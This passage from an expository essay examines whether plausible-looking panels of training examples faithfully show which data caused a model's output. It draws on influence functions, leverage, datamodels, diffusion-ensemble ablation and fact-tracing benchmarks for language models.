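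Whether a redundant example "caused" the output depends partly on the definition of cause. In the regression with the penalty, any one look-alike alone would give a prediction of 0.909, so each is nearly sufficient although none is necessary. The leave-one-out effect measures only necessity. The Shapley value, another definition, averages an example's effect over training subsets of every size and gives identical examples equal shares. Each look-alike would then score 0.099 instead of 0.001, which is much closer to what a reader would expect. However, Hammoudeh and Lowd note that computing Shapley values exactly can require training up to $2^n$ models. Shapley values also do not predict what would happen if someone deleted the example on the panel.

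### Leverage

*Modern Subsampling Methods for Large-Scale Least Squares Regression* (2021) defines a point's leverage as the rate at which the fitted value at that point changes with the point's own label. In linear regression, leverage depends only on the inputs and is large for points far from the rest of the data. For a line through the origin, it is $x_i^2/\sum_j x_j^2$. In the first regression, each look-alike has leverage 0.009 and the distant point has leverage 0.909.

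Leverage also makes influence functions inaccurate, even in linear regression, where people usually trust them. Hu and colleagues use a result from the 1970s to show this:

$$\text{leave-one-out effect} = \frac{\text{influence estimate}}{1-h}.$$

For a look-alike the correction is under 1%. For the distant point the true effect is 0.909, 11 times the influence estimate of 0.083. The influence function still ranks the distant point first here, but Hu and colleagues prove that in other regressions the same error ranks the wrong example first. They warn that estimates can correlate highly with the true effects and still mislead about extreme examples.

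The problem becomes more common as models grow relative to their data. Without a penalty on large parameters, the leverages in a linear regression sum to the number of parameters, so the average leverage rises as the number of parameters approaches the number of examples. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, trained logistic regressions on features from pretrained networks, including a dog and fish task with 2,048 features and only 1,800 images. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data at a time and refitted the models. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the resulting change, while scores multiplied by $1/(1-h)$ matched it closely. The two scores agreed when examples far outnumbered features or when the penalty was strong.

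In another test, Rubinstein and Hopkins added a mislabelled copy of a test image to the training set, such as a car labelled as a truck. The ordinary scores tended to understate how much removing the copy would change the model's answer for that image. So a high-leverage example can look exactly like the query, as long as the training set has little else like it. Rescaling doesn't solve redundancy, however, because it still estimates a group's effect by adding up single scores. In the regression with the penalty, the ten rescaled scores sum to 0.011, while the group effect is 0.990.

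A line with one parameter exaggerates a distant point's influence because it cannot pass through both that point and the look-alikes. If we add an intercept, the line passes through $(1,1)$ and $(10,0)$ exactly and predicts 1 for the query. Removing either the distant point or any one look-alike then leaves the prediction at 1. Removing all ten look-alikes changes it to 0, because the smallest parameters that fit the remaining point give 0.

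Neural networks have many parameters and can often separate unlike examples in this way, though they reuse features across examples too. The regressions also leave out the random starting point and training order, and their look-alikes are exact copies, while real ones differ in ways that may matter. The regressions show that a distant example can dominate a prediction, but not how often this happens.

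### Fit

Well-fitted examples get low scores because their gradients contain the model's error as a factor. In logistic regression with two classes, the gradient is $(p_i-y_i)\,x_i$, where $p_i-y_i$ is the error. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.999, the size of the error is 0.001. If it gives the correct label a probability of 0.1, the size is 0.9, which is 900 times as large. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty.

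The low score may be right. In the regression with the penalty, the look-alikes have tiny errors because the model already learns from each point's neighbours what it would learn from that point, so removing one changes almost nothing.

An influence estimate may also be badly wrong. Suppose one training point has a feature that no other point has, with input 1 and label 1, and the penalty on that feature's weight is 0.01. The model predicts 0.990 for this point and for any query that has only this feature. Without the point the prediction is 0, but the influence estimate is just 0.0098, about a hundredth of the true effect. The model's error on this point is small because it has memorised the point. Its error would also be small on an example whose content it could have learned from the rest of the data, and the two examples would look equally relevant on a panel. Dividing the estimate by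 $1-h$, where $h$ is the point's leverage, gives the exact answer here, but deep networks have no equally simple correction.

TracIn avoids part of the problem because it also uses checkpoints from earlier in training, when the model's error on the example was still large. Hammoudeh and Lowd also describe a method related to RelatIF that scales every gradient to length one, so well-fitted examples can appear near the top. But they stress that the size of a gradient significantly affects training.

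### Shared features

A training example can contribute to one aspect of a language model's output (its format, topic, style or content) without contributing to the others. Gradient scores add up contributions over all the model's parameters, so anything the example and the output have in common can raise the score.

Suppose the query is "The capital of Peru is Lima." Document A says "The capital of Chile is Santiago", and document B is a travel diary that mentions the Peruvian government buildings in Lima. Suppose also that each gradient has just two parts, one for the sentence pattern and one for the fact about Peru. The numbers are invented, and the scores are plain products without the Hessian.

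| Text | Pattern part | Fact part | Score for the whole sentence | Score for "Lima" over "Cusco" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Query | 3 | 1 | | |
| Document A | 3 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Document B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Document A gets the higher score for the whole sentence, and it looks right because it shares the sentence's topic and nearly all its words. The score may even be faithful, since the loss covers every word of the query and document A could help the model predict the first few. But that score does not explain why the model outputs "Lima". Heo and colleagues point out that the user chooses the quantity whose change the scores estimate. If the user chooses the difference between the log-probabilities of "Lima" and "Cusco" in the same sentence, the part of the query's gradient that comes from the sentence pattern cancels, and only document B keeps a positive score.

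The design of an attribution method can also affect which examples rank highest. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025) discusses a version of TracIn that uses only a model's word embeddings. It adds up contributions from the tokens (words or pieces of words) that both texts contain, including the special tokens that mark structure. Two texts could therefore get part of their score from common words that have nothing to do with the claim. When a method averages over several layers, one layer with large scores can also outweigh the others, and positive and negative scores can cancel.

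To test how much the choice of layers matters, Vitel and Chhabra added noise to the training data of eight language-understanding tasks and fine-tuned models of up to 7 billion parameters on them. They then removed the 30% of examples with the lowest influence and trained again. Scores from middle attention layers were better for finding harmful examples than scores from the embedding layers that earlier work had recommended, and combining the layers' rankings or votes often worked better than averaging their scores. One model can therefore produce several rankings of the same examples, depending on a choice of layers that a reader of the panel never sees. Because the experiment tested data cleaning, it does not show which layers best explain a single output.

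### What is a plausible panel worth?

Since plausible panels can come from both faithful and unfaithful methods, their value as evidence depends on how often each kind of method produces them. Bayes' rule says that

$$\frac{P(\text{faithful}\mid\text{plausible})}{P(\text{unfaithful}\mid\text{plausible})} = \frac{P(\text{faithful})}{P(\text{unfaithful})}\times\frac{P(\text{plausible}\mid\text{faithful})}{P(\text{plausible}\mid\text{unfaithful})}.$$

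The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. A plausible panel is strong evidence that the method is faithful if this ratio is far above 1, but little evidence if it is close to 1.

The rates below are illustrative, not measured. They assume that a faithful method gives a plausible panel 95% of the time. They also assume that, before seeing the panel, the reader thinks the method is equally likely to be faithful or to be the alternative named in the row.

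| Alternative to a faithful method | Plausible panels from the alternative | Chance of faithful after a plausible panel | Chance of faithful after an implausible panel |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Broken code | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| Unfaithful similarity method | 90% | 51% | 33% |

Inspection finds bugs but cannot choose between reasonable methods, because a plausible panel is much more likely under the faithful method than under broken code, but almost equally likely under the similarity method. The likelihood ratios are 95 for the faithful method over broken code and about 1.06 for the faithful method over the similarity method. If the reader starts with a one-third probability on each of the three possibilities, one plausible panel cuts the probability of broken code to about 0.5% and leaves 51% for the faithful method and 48% for the similarity method.

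Faithful methods probably give plausible panels less than 95% of the time, since the odd-looking outliers in Barshan and colleagues' retraining test did affect their queries. If the rate were only 60%, and the alternative were a method that ranks examples by similarity, a plausible panel would lower the chance that the method is faithful from 50% to 40%. Nobody knows the true rates for a new method on a new model, so a reader cannot be sure whether a plausible panel is evidence for or against the method being faithful.

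### Do models generalise by similarity?

A good reply to these objections to inspection is that models do generalise by similarity. A classifier recognises a new photograph of a dog because the photograph resembles dogs in the training data. Resemblance should therefore predict influence, and the "unfaithful similarity method" in the table may be more faithful than its name suggests.

There is mathematics behind this. Hammoudeh and Lowd set out the representer theorem, which covers linear models trained with a penalty on the squared size of the parameters. The prediction of such a model is exactly a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples:

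$$f(x_q)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q).$$

The same formula applies to a neural network's last layer if that layer has such a penalty and has converged. The network's internal features then take the place of the raw inputs.

The formula supports the reply only in part. The weight $\alpha_i$ depends on how badly the model fits the example, which a reader cannot see. The formula also measures similarity as a product of inputs or features, which may differ from the similarity a reader sees. In the first regression, the product with the query is 1 for a look-alike and 10 for the distant point, so by this measure the distant point is ten times as similar to the query.

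Experiments also partly support the reply. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe work by Jia and colleagues, who extracted features with a pretrained model and computed exact leave-one-out effects for a nearest-neighbour classifier on those features. Across several kinds of data and tasks, the rankings were generally similar to those from real leave-one-out retraining. A nearest-neighbour classifier uses only the labels of the closest examples, so a proxy based entirely on resemblance came close to the real ranking.

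Heo and colleagues found more mixed results when they selected training data for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. For each task, each method picked 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples. On GSM8K, a set of short arithmetic problems, two methods that choose examples by their similarity to the task reached about 58% accuracy, compared with 47% for random selection and 19% for ordinary influence functions. On the algebra problems of AQuA, one similarity method reached 8% and the other 25%, the same as random selection. Averaged over seven tasks, both similarity methods were slightly worse than random selection. Heo and colleagues suspect that similarity does well on GSM8K because its problems are so uniform that near-copies are useful. The poor result for influence functions also fits their argument that the highest-scoring examples tend to repeat one another.

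Resemblance is therefore most likely to predict influence when it is measured in the features the model uses, the question is about a whole cluster of examples, and the model is flexible enough to keep unlike examples apart. The line with an intercept meets all three conditions. Resemblance predicts much less when the question is about a single example with many near-copies, a rare example with high leverage, or a fact that the reader is trying to trace by matching topic and wording. A reader can't tell from the panel which situation applies, because the look-alikes appear the same in all of them.

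## Image models: what happens when the look-alikes are removed

One way to test whether look-alikes caused an output is to remove them from the training data and generate the output again. Image generators suit this test well. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. If two diffusion models start from the same noise, any difference between their pictures comes from the models. A researcher can therefore remove a training image, start again from the same noise and see what changed.

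*Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024) builds a generator out of parts that can be switched off, which avoids training a new model each time training examples are removed.

### Removing an image without retraining

Dai and Gifford's generator is an ensemble of small diffusion models. At each step, every member estimates the noise in the picture, and the ensemble uses the average. Each member trains on a different part of the data, usually about half of it. To remove the influence of one training image, they switch off every member that trained on it and average the remaining members' estimates.

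A toy ensemble with four members and six training images shows how this works.

| Training image | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| A | yes | yes | | |
| B | yes | | yes | |
| C | yes | | | yes |
| D | | yes | yes | |
| E | | yes | | yes |
| F | | | yes | yes |

Removing image A means switching off members 1 and 2. Members 3 and 4 were not trained on A, and each of the other five images was used to train at least one of them. The same holds for any other image, because every image goes to the same number of members and no two images go to the same set of members. With an even number $n$ of members, the scheme can handle up to $\binom{n}{n/2}$ images, which is 6 for four members and 705,432 for 22.

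The table also shows that removing one image can change the weight of others. Half of the original members had seen F, but both of the remaining members have. In an ensemble of 22, another image may share ten of A's eleven members, and then only one of the eleven remaining members has seen it. Dai and Gifford call their counterfactuals exact, which is right in the sense that no remaining member has seen the removed image, but the generated picture may also change because of these shifts in weight.

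The test compared the method with real retraining on two sets of 384 small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. Each set required training 385 models, one on all the images and one for each image, with that image replaced by a black one. Apart from the replacement, all the models for a set started with the same parameters and saw the same batches in the same order.

For each of 1,024 generated pictures, Dai and Gifford then made two lists of eight training images. The visual list contained the images closest to the picture in pixel distance, and the counterfactual list contained those whose removal changed the picture most. They counted the pictures whose two lists shared at least one image.

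| Source of the counterfactual list | Pictures with any overlap, out of 1,024 |
|---|---:|
| Chance | 159 |
| Ablation (switching members off) | 272 |
| Retraining | 283 |
| Fast approximation of ablation | 838 |

Both 272 and 283 are well above chance, since the standard deviation of the chance figure is only 12. Resemblance therefore helps somewhat in predicting effect. But for nearly three-quarters of the pictures, none of the eight most similar training images was among the eight that mattered most, even though the training set had only 384 images. Four other measures of image similarity gave counts between 225 and 279, so improving on pixel distance would probably not have helped much.

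The similar counts for ablation and retraining support the method less than they seem to, because each count only compares a counterfactual list with the visual list. The two methods could overlap with the visual list equally often while choosing different images.

The fast approximation in the last row of the table is the most awkward case for manual inspection. It uses derivatives to predict how the picture would change if some members were switched off. Dai and Gifford report that it predicts the results of ablation accurately, but here its top choices look much more like the generated picture than those from ablation or retraining do. Someone comparing panels by eye would probably prefer the approximation to the retraining results it is meant to stand in for. Dai and Gifford warn against treating agreement with visual similarity as a measure of performance.

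### The nearest image in a larger training set

Dai and Gifford then trained 23 ensembles on datasets ranging from 256 handwritten digits to 162,770 photographs of celebrities. They call each unit they removed a data source. For the faces and paintings, a source was all the images of one celebrity or by one artist. For the other datasets, it was a single image.

They generated up to 100 pictures with each ensemble and computed the effect of removing each source in turn. Then they found the training image most similar to each picture and ranked the effect of removing its source, from 0 for the smallest change to 1 for the largest. If resemblance predicted effect well, these ranks would be close to 1. They tended to be high for small training sets, but as the training sets grew, the ranks spread more and more evenly between 0 and 1, as they would for randomly chosen sources.

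The clearest example is the ensemble trained on 8,192 handwritten digits, where some generated digits looked almost the same as a digit in the training set. When Dai and Gifford removed that training digit and generated again from the same noise, the picture didn't visibly change. A reader shown the training digit in a panel would still have thought it an excellent attribution.

Redundancy would explain this, since a set of 8,192 digits contains many 7s with much the same slant and stroke. A larger set is more likely to contain a very close match to the output, which makes the nearest training image more convincing to a reader even though that image has less effect on the output.

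There is less evidence for the larger training sets. Dai and Gifford computed all the effects for 50 pictures from the ensemble trained on 8,192 digits, but for only six pictures from each of the two ensembles trained on 50,000 small photographs.

### Pictures that no single source explains

To measure how far any one source matters, Dai and Gifford define the counterfactual radius of a generated picture $y$:

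$$r(y)=\max_i\, d(y,\,y_{-i}),$$

where $y_{-i}$ is the picture generated from the same noise without source $i$, and $d$ is a distance between pictures. The radius is the largest change that removing any single source can produce. If it is zero, they call the picture unattributable. Whichever source someone names as its origin, the model makes exactly the same picture without it.

A radius of exactly zero is unlikely when pixels can take any shade, so Dai and Gifford looked for pictures with a radius of zero using an ensemble that draws digits in pure black and white. To save computation, they randomly divided the 59,984 training digits into 190 sources of about 316 digits each and removed one source at a time. For 14 of the 3,731 generated digits, none of the 190 removals changed a single pixel.

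For ordinary images, they propose the looser term "nearly unattributable", which means that the radius is below a chosen threshold. They found that the average radius fell as the training set grew. Extrapolating this trend to 100 million training images, about 600 times their largest training set, they estimated that the changes would be too small to see. The trend was clear for pixel distance, but for two of the four distance measures based on neural networks, it was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

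Dai and Gifford conclude that leave-one-out analysis is no longer well founded for models trained on large datasets. This seems right if the trend continues, because removing any single example would have almost no measurable effect. They also conclude that unattributable pictures might get around existing copyright standards, since the model can make them without access to any given work. This is more doubtful, because a picture that depends on no single work may still depend on a group of them. Dai and Gifford acknowledge that they did not study the removal of several sources together.

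### What a near-zero effect leaves open

The evenly spread ranks are also harder to interpret than they look. When the effect of removing any single source is close to zero, small disturbances determine the order. The method itself introduces one such disturbance, because removing each source switches off a different set of members.

Suppose each measured effect is the real effect plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the look-alike's real effect is larger than every other image's by the same amount $\delta$. The look-alike's average rank on the scale from 0 to 1 is then about $\Phi(\delta/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

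| Advantage of the look-alike, $\delta$ | Its average rank |
|---:|---:|
| 3 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 |

In the last row, the look-alike still has the largest real effect of any image, but its average rank is close to a random image's. So evenly spread ranks are consistent with look-alikes having either no special effect or a small one each.

The results for the black-and-white digits don't settle the matter either. Each removal took out hundreds of images, but the groups were random, so a typical removal left more than 99% of any generated digit's look-alikes in place.

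Another limitation is that a distance has no sign. A large change shows that a source affected the picture, but the source may have pushed the model away from it, so some of the top images in a counterfactual list may be opponents.

Dai and Gifford's results are therefore a good reason not to name the nearest training image as a picture's source when the training set is large. But they don't show that the look-alikes are irrelevant as a group. Testing that requires removing many of them at once.

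### Removing hundreds of images at once

*Datamodels* reports such a test for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The researchers chose a test image, removed the training images that an attribution method ranked highest for it, and retrained. They removed between 10 and 1,280 images at a time, or up to 2.6% of the training set. For each removal, they trained 10 or 20 models and averaged the results to reduce training noise.

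The outcome they measured was the margin, which is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. A margin below zero means that the model gets the image wrong. They compared four rankings:

- the weights of a datamodel
- TracIn scores
- influence functions, computed for the last layer only
- nearest neighbours in the classifier's own embedding

Removing the groups chosen by datamodel weights had by far the largest effects. TracIn came second and the embedding neighbours third, ahead of influence functions. In this retraining test, a ranking based purely on resemblance did better than a method meant to estimate cause, though influence functions might have done better if they had covered more than one layer.

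When datamodels chose which training images to remove, removing 40 for each test image was enough to make the classifier wrong on 20% of the test images. With the best of the other rankings, it took over 600. For about half of the test images, a datamodel could find 250 or fewer training images whose removal led to a wrong answer. Retraining confirmed over 90% of the datamodel estimates, compared with 60% for the other rankings.

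The number of images removed does not explain these effects, because removing as many as 2,560 images with a datamodel weight of zero barely changed the margin. The classifier's answer depended on a fairly small group of particular images.

The images with the largest positive weights usually look like the test image and belong to its class, so the removal results are good evidence that look-alikes matter as a group. They are less encouraging for someone reading a panel, because many of the 5,000 training images in each CIFAR-10 class would pass as relevant to a given test image. Choosing neighbours by embedding distance took more than 15 times as many removals to change a fifth of the answers as choosing images by datamodel weight, and there is no reason to think that a person choosing by eye would do better. Averaging the distances over 1,000 trained models didn't help, so noise in a single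 embedding was not the problem.

### A baseline built from the images alone

The choice of embedding does make a difference, however. In *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*, Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) found that resemblance, if measured well, could compete with methods that need much more computation. They took features from MoCo, which trains a network on images without using their labels. For each query, they ranked only the training images of the same class, using a simple classifier trained to separate the query from all the other images in its class. Compared with plain distance, this gives more weight to whatever is distinctive about the query. The ranking used no information about the model whose predictions it was meant to explain.

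Singla and colleagues tested the rankings on 100 CIFAR-10 images. Removing up to 1,280 training examples per image, as ranked by their baseline, could make the classifier wrong on 55% of the images. The figure was 28% for TRAK with 20 trained models and 31% for datamodels built from 10,000 trained models. On ImageNet they tested 30 images, and the baseline needed fewer than 130 removals for 16 of them. TRAK with four models needed far more, and its files already took up 160 GB. Each ImageNet removal was tested with a single training run, so chance probably accounts for some of the changed answers with both methods.

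These results also help explain why the embedding neighbours in *Datamodels* did less well. Those neighbours came from a classifier trained with labels, and Singla and colleagues found that features learned with labels generally worked worse than those learned without them. A classifier is trained only to tell horses from other classes, so its features may discard many of the details that make one horse resemble another.

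The baseline looked even better when Singla and colleagues changed the labels of training images instead of removing them. Mislabeling fewer than 30 images could change the answer for 47% of the test images, compared with 50% for datamodels built from 300,000 models and 20% for TRAK with 100 models. But this test is weaker evidence of what caused the original answer, because putting the wrong label on a query's look-alikes teaches the model something false about images of that kind. As *Datamodels* points out, this can change the answer even if the correct answer never depended on a small group of images.

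Removing images tests cause more directly, and on this test the datamodels built from 300,000 models still did better than the baseline. For groups of under 200 images, so did a ranking that compares the directions of the classifier's own gradients. The baseline also had a linear datamodeling score of only 0.08, against 0.22 for TRAK with 100 models and 0.56 for the largest datamodels. Singla and colleagues reply that the score measures the effects of random changes to the training data, while people debugging a model care about changes aimed at one prediction. That is a fair point about debugging, but a score of 0.08 still means that the ranking is very poor at predicting the effects of most changes to the data.

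A side experiment directly relevant to manual inspection repeated the removals with DreamSim, a similarity measure tuned on people's judgements of which images look alike. Resemblance predicted the effect of removals fairly well in these experiments, but DreamSim predicted it no better than the MoCo features did.

### Plausible panels with weak effects

The latest comparison comes from diffusion models, and it is less favourable to resemblance. Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, start from the way these models work. At each noise level, the model has a "score", which is the direction in which it would move a noisy picture to make it more likely. Liu and colleagues define the influence of a training image $z_i$ on a generated picture $\hat{x}$ as the expected difference between two models' scores:

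$$\tau(z_i,\hat{x})=\mathbb{E}_{\sigma,\mathbf{n}}\left[\left\lVert s_\theta(\hat{x}_{\sigma,\mathbf{n}})-s_{\theta\setminus i}(\hat{x}_{\sigma,\mathbf{n}})\right\rVert^2\right].$$

Here $\hat{x}_{\sigma,\mathbf{n}}$ is the generated picture with noise $\mathbf{n}$ added at level $\sigma$, $s_\theta$ is the original model's score, and $s_{\theta\setminus i}$ is the score of a model trained without $z_i$. If the two models would denoise the picture in the same way, $z_i$ had no influence on the picture. Most earlier gradient methods estimate a change in the training loss, which may not match a change in the picture.

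Computing this exactly would require retraining for every image, so Liu and colleagues use a method they call TID, which estimates it from gradients and curvature, much as an influence function does. They also train a small network, TIDE, to reproduce TID's rankings from the diffusion model's internal activations.

For their retraining test, they generated 20 pictures, took the top 2% of the training set for each picture according to one attribution method, removed all of these images together and retrained the model. Then they generated the 20 pictures again from the same noise. They repeated this six times for each of three datasets: CIFAR-10 (small photographs), ArtBench-10 (paintings) and MS-COCO (captioned everyday scenes).

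The result is the area under a curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a picture changes more after the method's removals than a picture does after random removals. A score of 0.5 is no better than random, and 1 is perfect. The table averages the AUC over four measures of how much the pictures changed.

| Ranking method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP neighbours | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 |
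| DINO neighbours | 0.631 | 0.567 | 0.731 |
| D-TRAK | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| DAS | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
| MUCS | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
| TIDE | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

The methods in the first two rows use CLIP and DINO, which are general-purpose image encoders, to rank training images only by their similarity to the generated picture. D-TRAK and DAS are gradient methods related to TRAK. MUCS makes the model unlearn the generated picture and then checks which training images the model has become worse at.

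On CIFAR-10 and ArtBench-10 the encoders did only a little better than random removal, although their panels looked fine. Liu and colleagues show the eight top-ranked training images for one picture from each dataset. Every method returned skateboarding scenes for a generated skateboarding scene. For a generated car, every method except D-TRAK returned mostly cars, while D-TRAK's choices also included boats, aircraft and a dog. A reader would surely have rated D-TRAK worst, yet its average on CIFAR-10 was slightly higher than either encoder's. Its lead over DINO is within the margin of error, and one car can't represent a whole dataset, but a reader couldn't have told from the panel that D-TRAK's choices were at least as good. Liu and colleagues conclude that plausible images at the top of a ranking are not by themselves evidence of faithful attribution.

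The methods differed more in the images they ranked lowest. CLIP put posters full of text there, and DINO put animals there for the car. TID and TIDE tended to rank images with little visual content last, such as sparse line drawings or single objects on a white background. It isn't obvious in advance which kind of image a faithful method should rank last.

The design of the test may partly explain the encoders' poor result. The encoders often selected the same typical images for several of the 20 pictures, so they removed fewer images in total. On ArtBench-10, CLIP removed 21% of the training set and TID removed 29%. But on CIFAR-10, DINO and DAS both removed 27.5%, and DAS still scored 0.762 against DINO's 0.631.

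MS-COCO is an exception, where DINO almost tied with DAS and did slightly better than D-TRAK. Liu and colleagues also used CLIP similarity to measure only how much the content of the pictures had changed. On that measure, the two encoders scored 0.811 and 0.799, slightly above TID's 0.788. These differences are within the margin of error, and using CLIP to evaluate images selected with CLIP is somewhat circular. Still, for pictures of varied scenes, removing images with similar content seems to change the content of the output about as much as removing the images that TID selects.

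The results contradict those of Singla and colleagues less than they first seem to. Singla and colleagues studied classifiers, ranked only images of the same class and used features from a MoCo encoder, which for CIFAR-10 they had trained on CIFAR-10 itself. In their tests, DINO was the only encoder trained without labels that failed to beat ordinary classifier features. Liu and colleagues did not test the MoCo baseline, so it may do better on diffusion models than CLIP and DINO did.

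TIDE itself ranks training images by their similarity to the query in an embedding. Unlike CLIP's, this embedding comes from the diffusion model's own activations, and Liu and colleagues trained it to copy a method that estimates influence. Ranking by similarity scored 0.858 on CIFAR-10 with TIDE's embedding and 0.613 with CLIP's. Similarity can therefore be a good guide to influence, but it has to be derived from the model, and a person cannot judge it by looking at two pictures.

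Normalisation, which RelatIF uses to keep outliers out of panels, also made TID's scores more faithful in this study. When Liu and colleagues put the size of the gradients back into TID, its average on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.835 to 0.783. Correcting for leverage made almost no difference. Both results come from groups of about 1,000 images per picture and may not hold for single examples.

### When looking is enough

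Dai and Gifford accept that visual comparison can work when a generative model directly copies its training data. If a generated picture repeats an arbitrary detail of one training photograph, such as a watermark or the exact folds of a curtain, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. We can then conclude without a retraining test that the model got the detail from that photograph or a copy of it.

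A close match between a generated image and a training image is weaker evidence of copying when many other images would match equally well. A generated 7 may be almost identical to a training 7 only because there are few ways to draw a 7. A simple control is to search for the nearest match among images of the same kind that the model never trained on. If that search finds equally close matches, the resemblance is not evidence of copying, but it probably is if the training image is much closer than any of them.

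Even when a generated image is clearly a copy, the reader can't always trace it to a single file. If the training set contains the same photograph 20 times, the reader can tell which photograph the model reproduced, but not which of the 20 copies it learned from. This matters if different people supplied the copies and expect payment. Liu and colleagues advise caution in using attribution scores to divide up compensation or to assess infringement, because the scores alone do not establish copying.

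## Language models: documents that state a fact and documents that taught it

For text, the most convincing look-alike is a document that states the same fact as the model's output. If a model says that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, most readers will accept a training document that says so and reject one about Prague. Since 2022, researchers have found in tests that the documents that state a fact are often not the ones that taught it to the model.

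### A benchmark for tracing facts

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, built the first benchmark for this task, which they call fact tracing. They took sentences from Wikipedia summaries, each labeled with the facts it states, and blanked out one name at a time to make about 1.56 million training examples. They then fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual language model, to fill in the blanks. They tested attribution methods only on facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. The model should have learned these facts from the sentences that state them, so a good attribution method should rank those sentences first.

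They scored each method by its mean reciprocal rank (MRR):

$$\mathrm{MRR}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{1}{\mathrm{rank}_q}.$$

Here $Q$ is the set of queries and $\mathrm{rank}_q$ is the position of the first sentence that states the fact. If that sentence comes first for one query and fourth for another, the MRR is $(1+0.25)/2=0.625$.

BM25 scored 0.78. The best version of TracIn scored 0.62, ranking by the model's internal representations scored 0.64, and the best combination of the two scored 0.68. Akyürek and colleagues tuned these methods carefully but did not tune BM25. To save computation, they had each method rank only a short list that included every correct sentence and up to about 300 distractors, which made the task easier than searching the whole training set.

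One result suggests that the benchmark does not measure very well which documents taught the model a fact. TracIn scored 0.62 with checkpoints from before fine-tuning, when the model still got these facts wrong, but only 0.49 with checkpoints from the fine-tuning that taught them. Akyürek and colleagues suspect a cause they call saturation. mT5's original training had already included Wikipedia, so the model may have nearly learned many of the facts before fine-tuning, leaving little signal in the fine-tuning gradients. TracIn beat BM25 on invented facts, which were worded to reduce the overlap between query and source.

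They also knew that their labels covered only direct statements. From a sentence saying that Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, a model can infer that he was born in Hawaii, but the benchmark would not count that sentence as a source.

### Removing the sentences that state the fact

In 2023, TRAK's developers ran the same benchmark on a smaller version of mT5. BM25 scored 0.77, TRAK 0.42 and TracIn 0.09, so TRAK looked much worse than a simple word search. They then ran a retraining test on 50 of the facts. They took the 500 sentences that TRAK ranked highest for each fact, removed all of them from the training set and fine-tuned the original model again. They repeated this with BM25's top 500 for each fact, and then with every sentence labelled as stating one of the 50 facts.

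| Sentences removed | Number removed | Accuracy lost on the 50 facts |
|---|---:|---:|
| TRAK's choices | 17,914 | 34 points |
| BM25's choices | 18,146 | 10 points |
| All sentences labelled as stating the facts | 10,780 | 12 points |

The results are averages over eight models. Accuracy on the 50 facts was 0% before fine-tuning and, by construction, 100% after fine-tuning on the full training set. Models fine-tuned without any labelled statements of these facts still got about 88% of them right.

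The TRAK paper offers several explanations. The labels may contain errors, though probably not enough to account for such a large gap. The model may also combine facts. For example, one training sentence could say that the largest pyramid is in Giza, and another that Giza is a city in Egypt. A model that learns both can answer which country has the largest pyramid, but neither sentence states the answer, so the benchmark counts neither as a source. A reader looking for a sentence that mentions both the pyramid and Egypt would reject them too. Finally, the model may learn a pattern of wording. A sentence saying that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian could help it call a person from Korea "Korean".

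Saturation could also explain part of the result. If mT5 almost knew the facts already, it may have needed only practice at filling in the right kind of blank. TRAK may then have found the sentences that gave the best practice, rather than the ones that taught these facts. The test can't rule this out, because it measured accuracy only on the 50 facts. Even without the sentences TRAK chose, the model got about two-thirds of them right. The experiment is therefore some evidence that TRAK finds the sentences that taught a fact, but it is better evidence that whether a sentence states a fact is a poor guide to whether it taught the model that fact.

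The TRAK paper reports a similar gap in a model trained to match photographs with captions. For one photograph of giraffes, the nearest training examples all showed giraffes. TRAK's top-ranked examples had captions containing the phrase "a couple of animals", and some of their photographs had no giraffes, possibly because the original photograph's caption did not mention giraffes. Across 100 photographs, removing the top 400 examples for each and retraining lowered the similarity between photograph and caption by 0.36 for TRAK's examples and by 0.11 for the nearest neighbours.

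### Separate measures for support and influence

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) measured separately whether a passage states a fact and whether it taught the model that fact. Their method, TrackStar, takes the gradients of the passage and the query, rescales them with statistics that the optimiser collects during training, compresses them and corrects them for curvature. The passage's score is the cosine between the two resulting vectors. They applied TrackStar to a language model with 8 billion parameters and searched all 365 million passages of its training set, without first filtering them by words shared with the query.

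At first, the same passages kept appearing for different queries because their wording resembled the queries' standard wording. Chang and colleagues reduced this repetition by including the queries' gradients in the curvature correction, which gave less weight to features common to all the queries.

To measure support, they used mean reciprocal rank (MRR) and the share of facts with at least one supporting passage in the top ten. To measure influence, they used what they call a tail-patch. They trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They averaged this over the top ten passages for each of 5,415 facts.

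BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the correct answer more. Many of TrackStar's passages stated the fact, while others reinforced general patterns, such as which names are common or what kind of answer usually follows a certain phrase. The two measures agreed more closely as models became larger and trained on more text.

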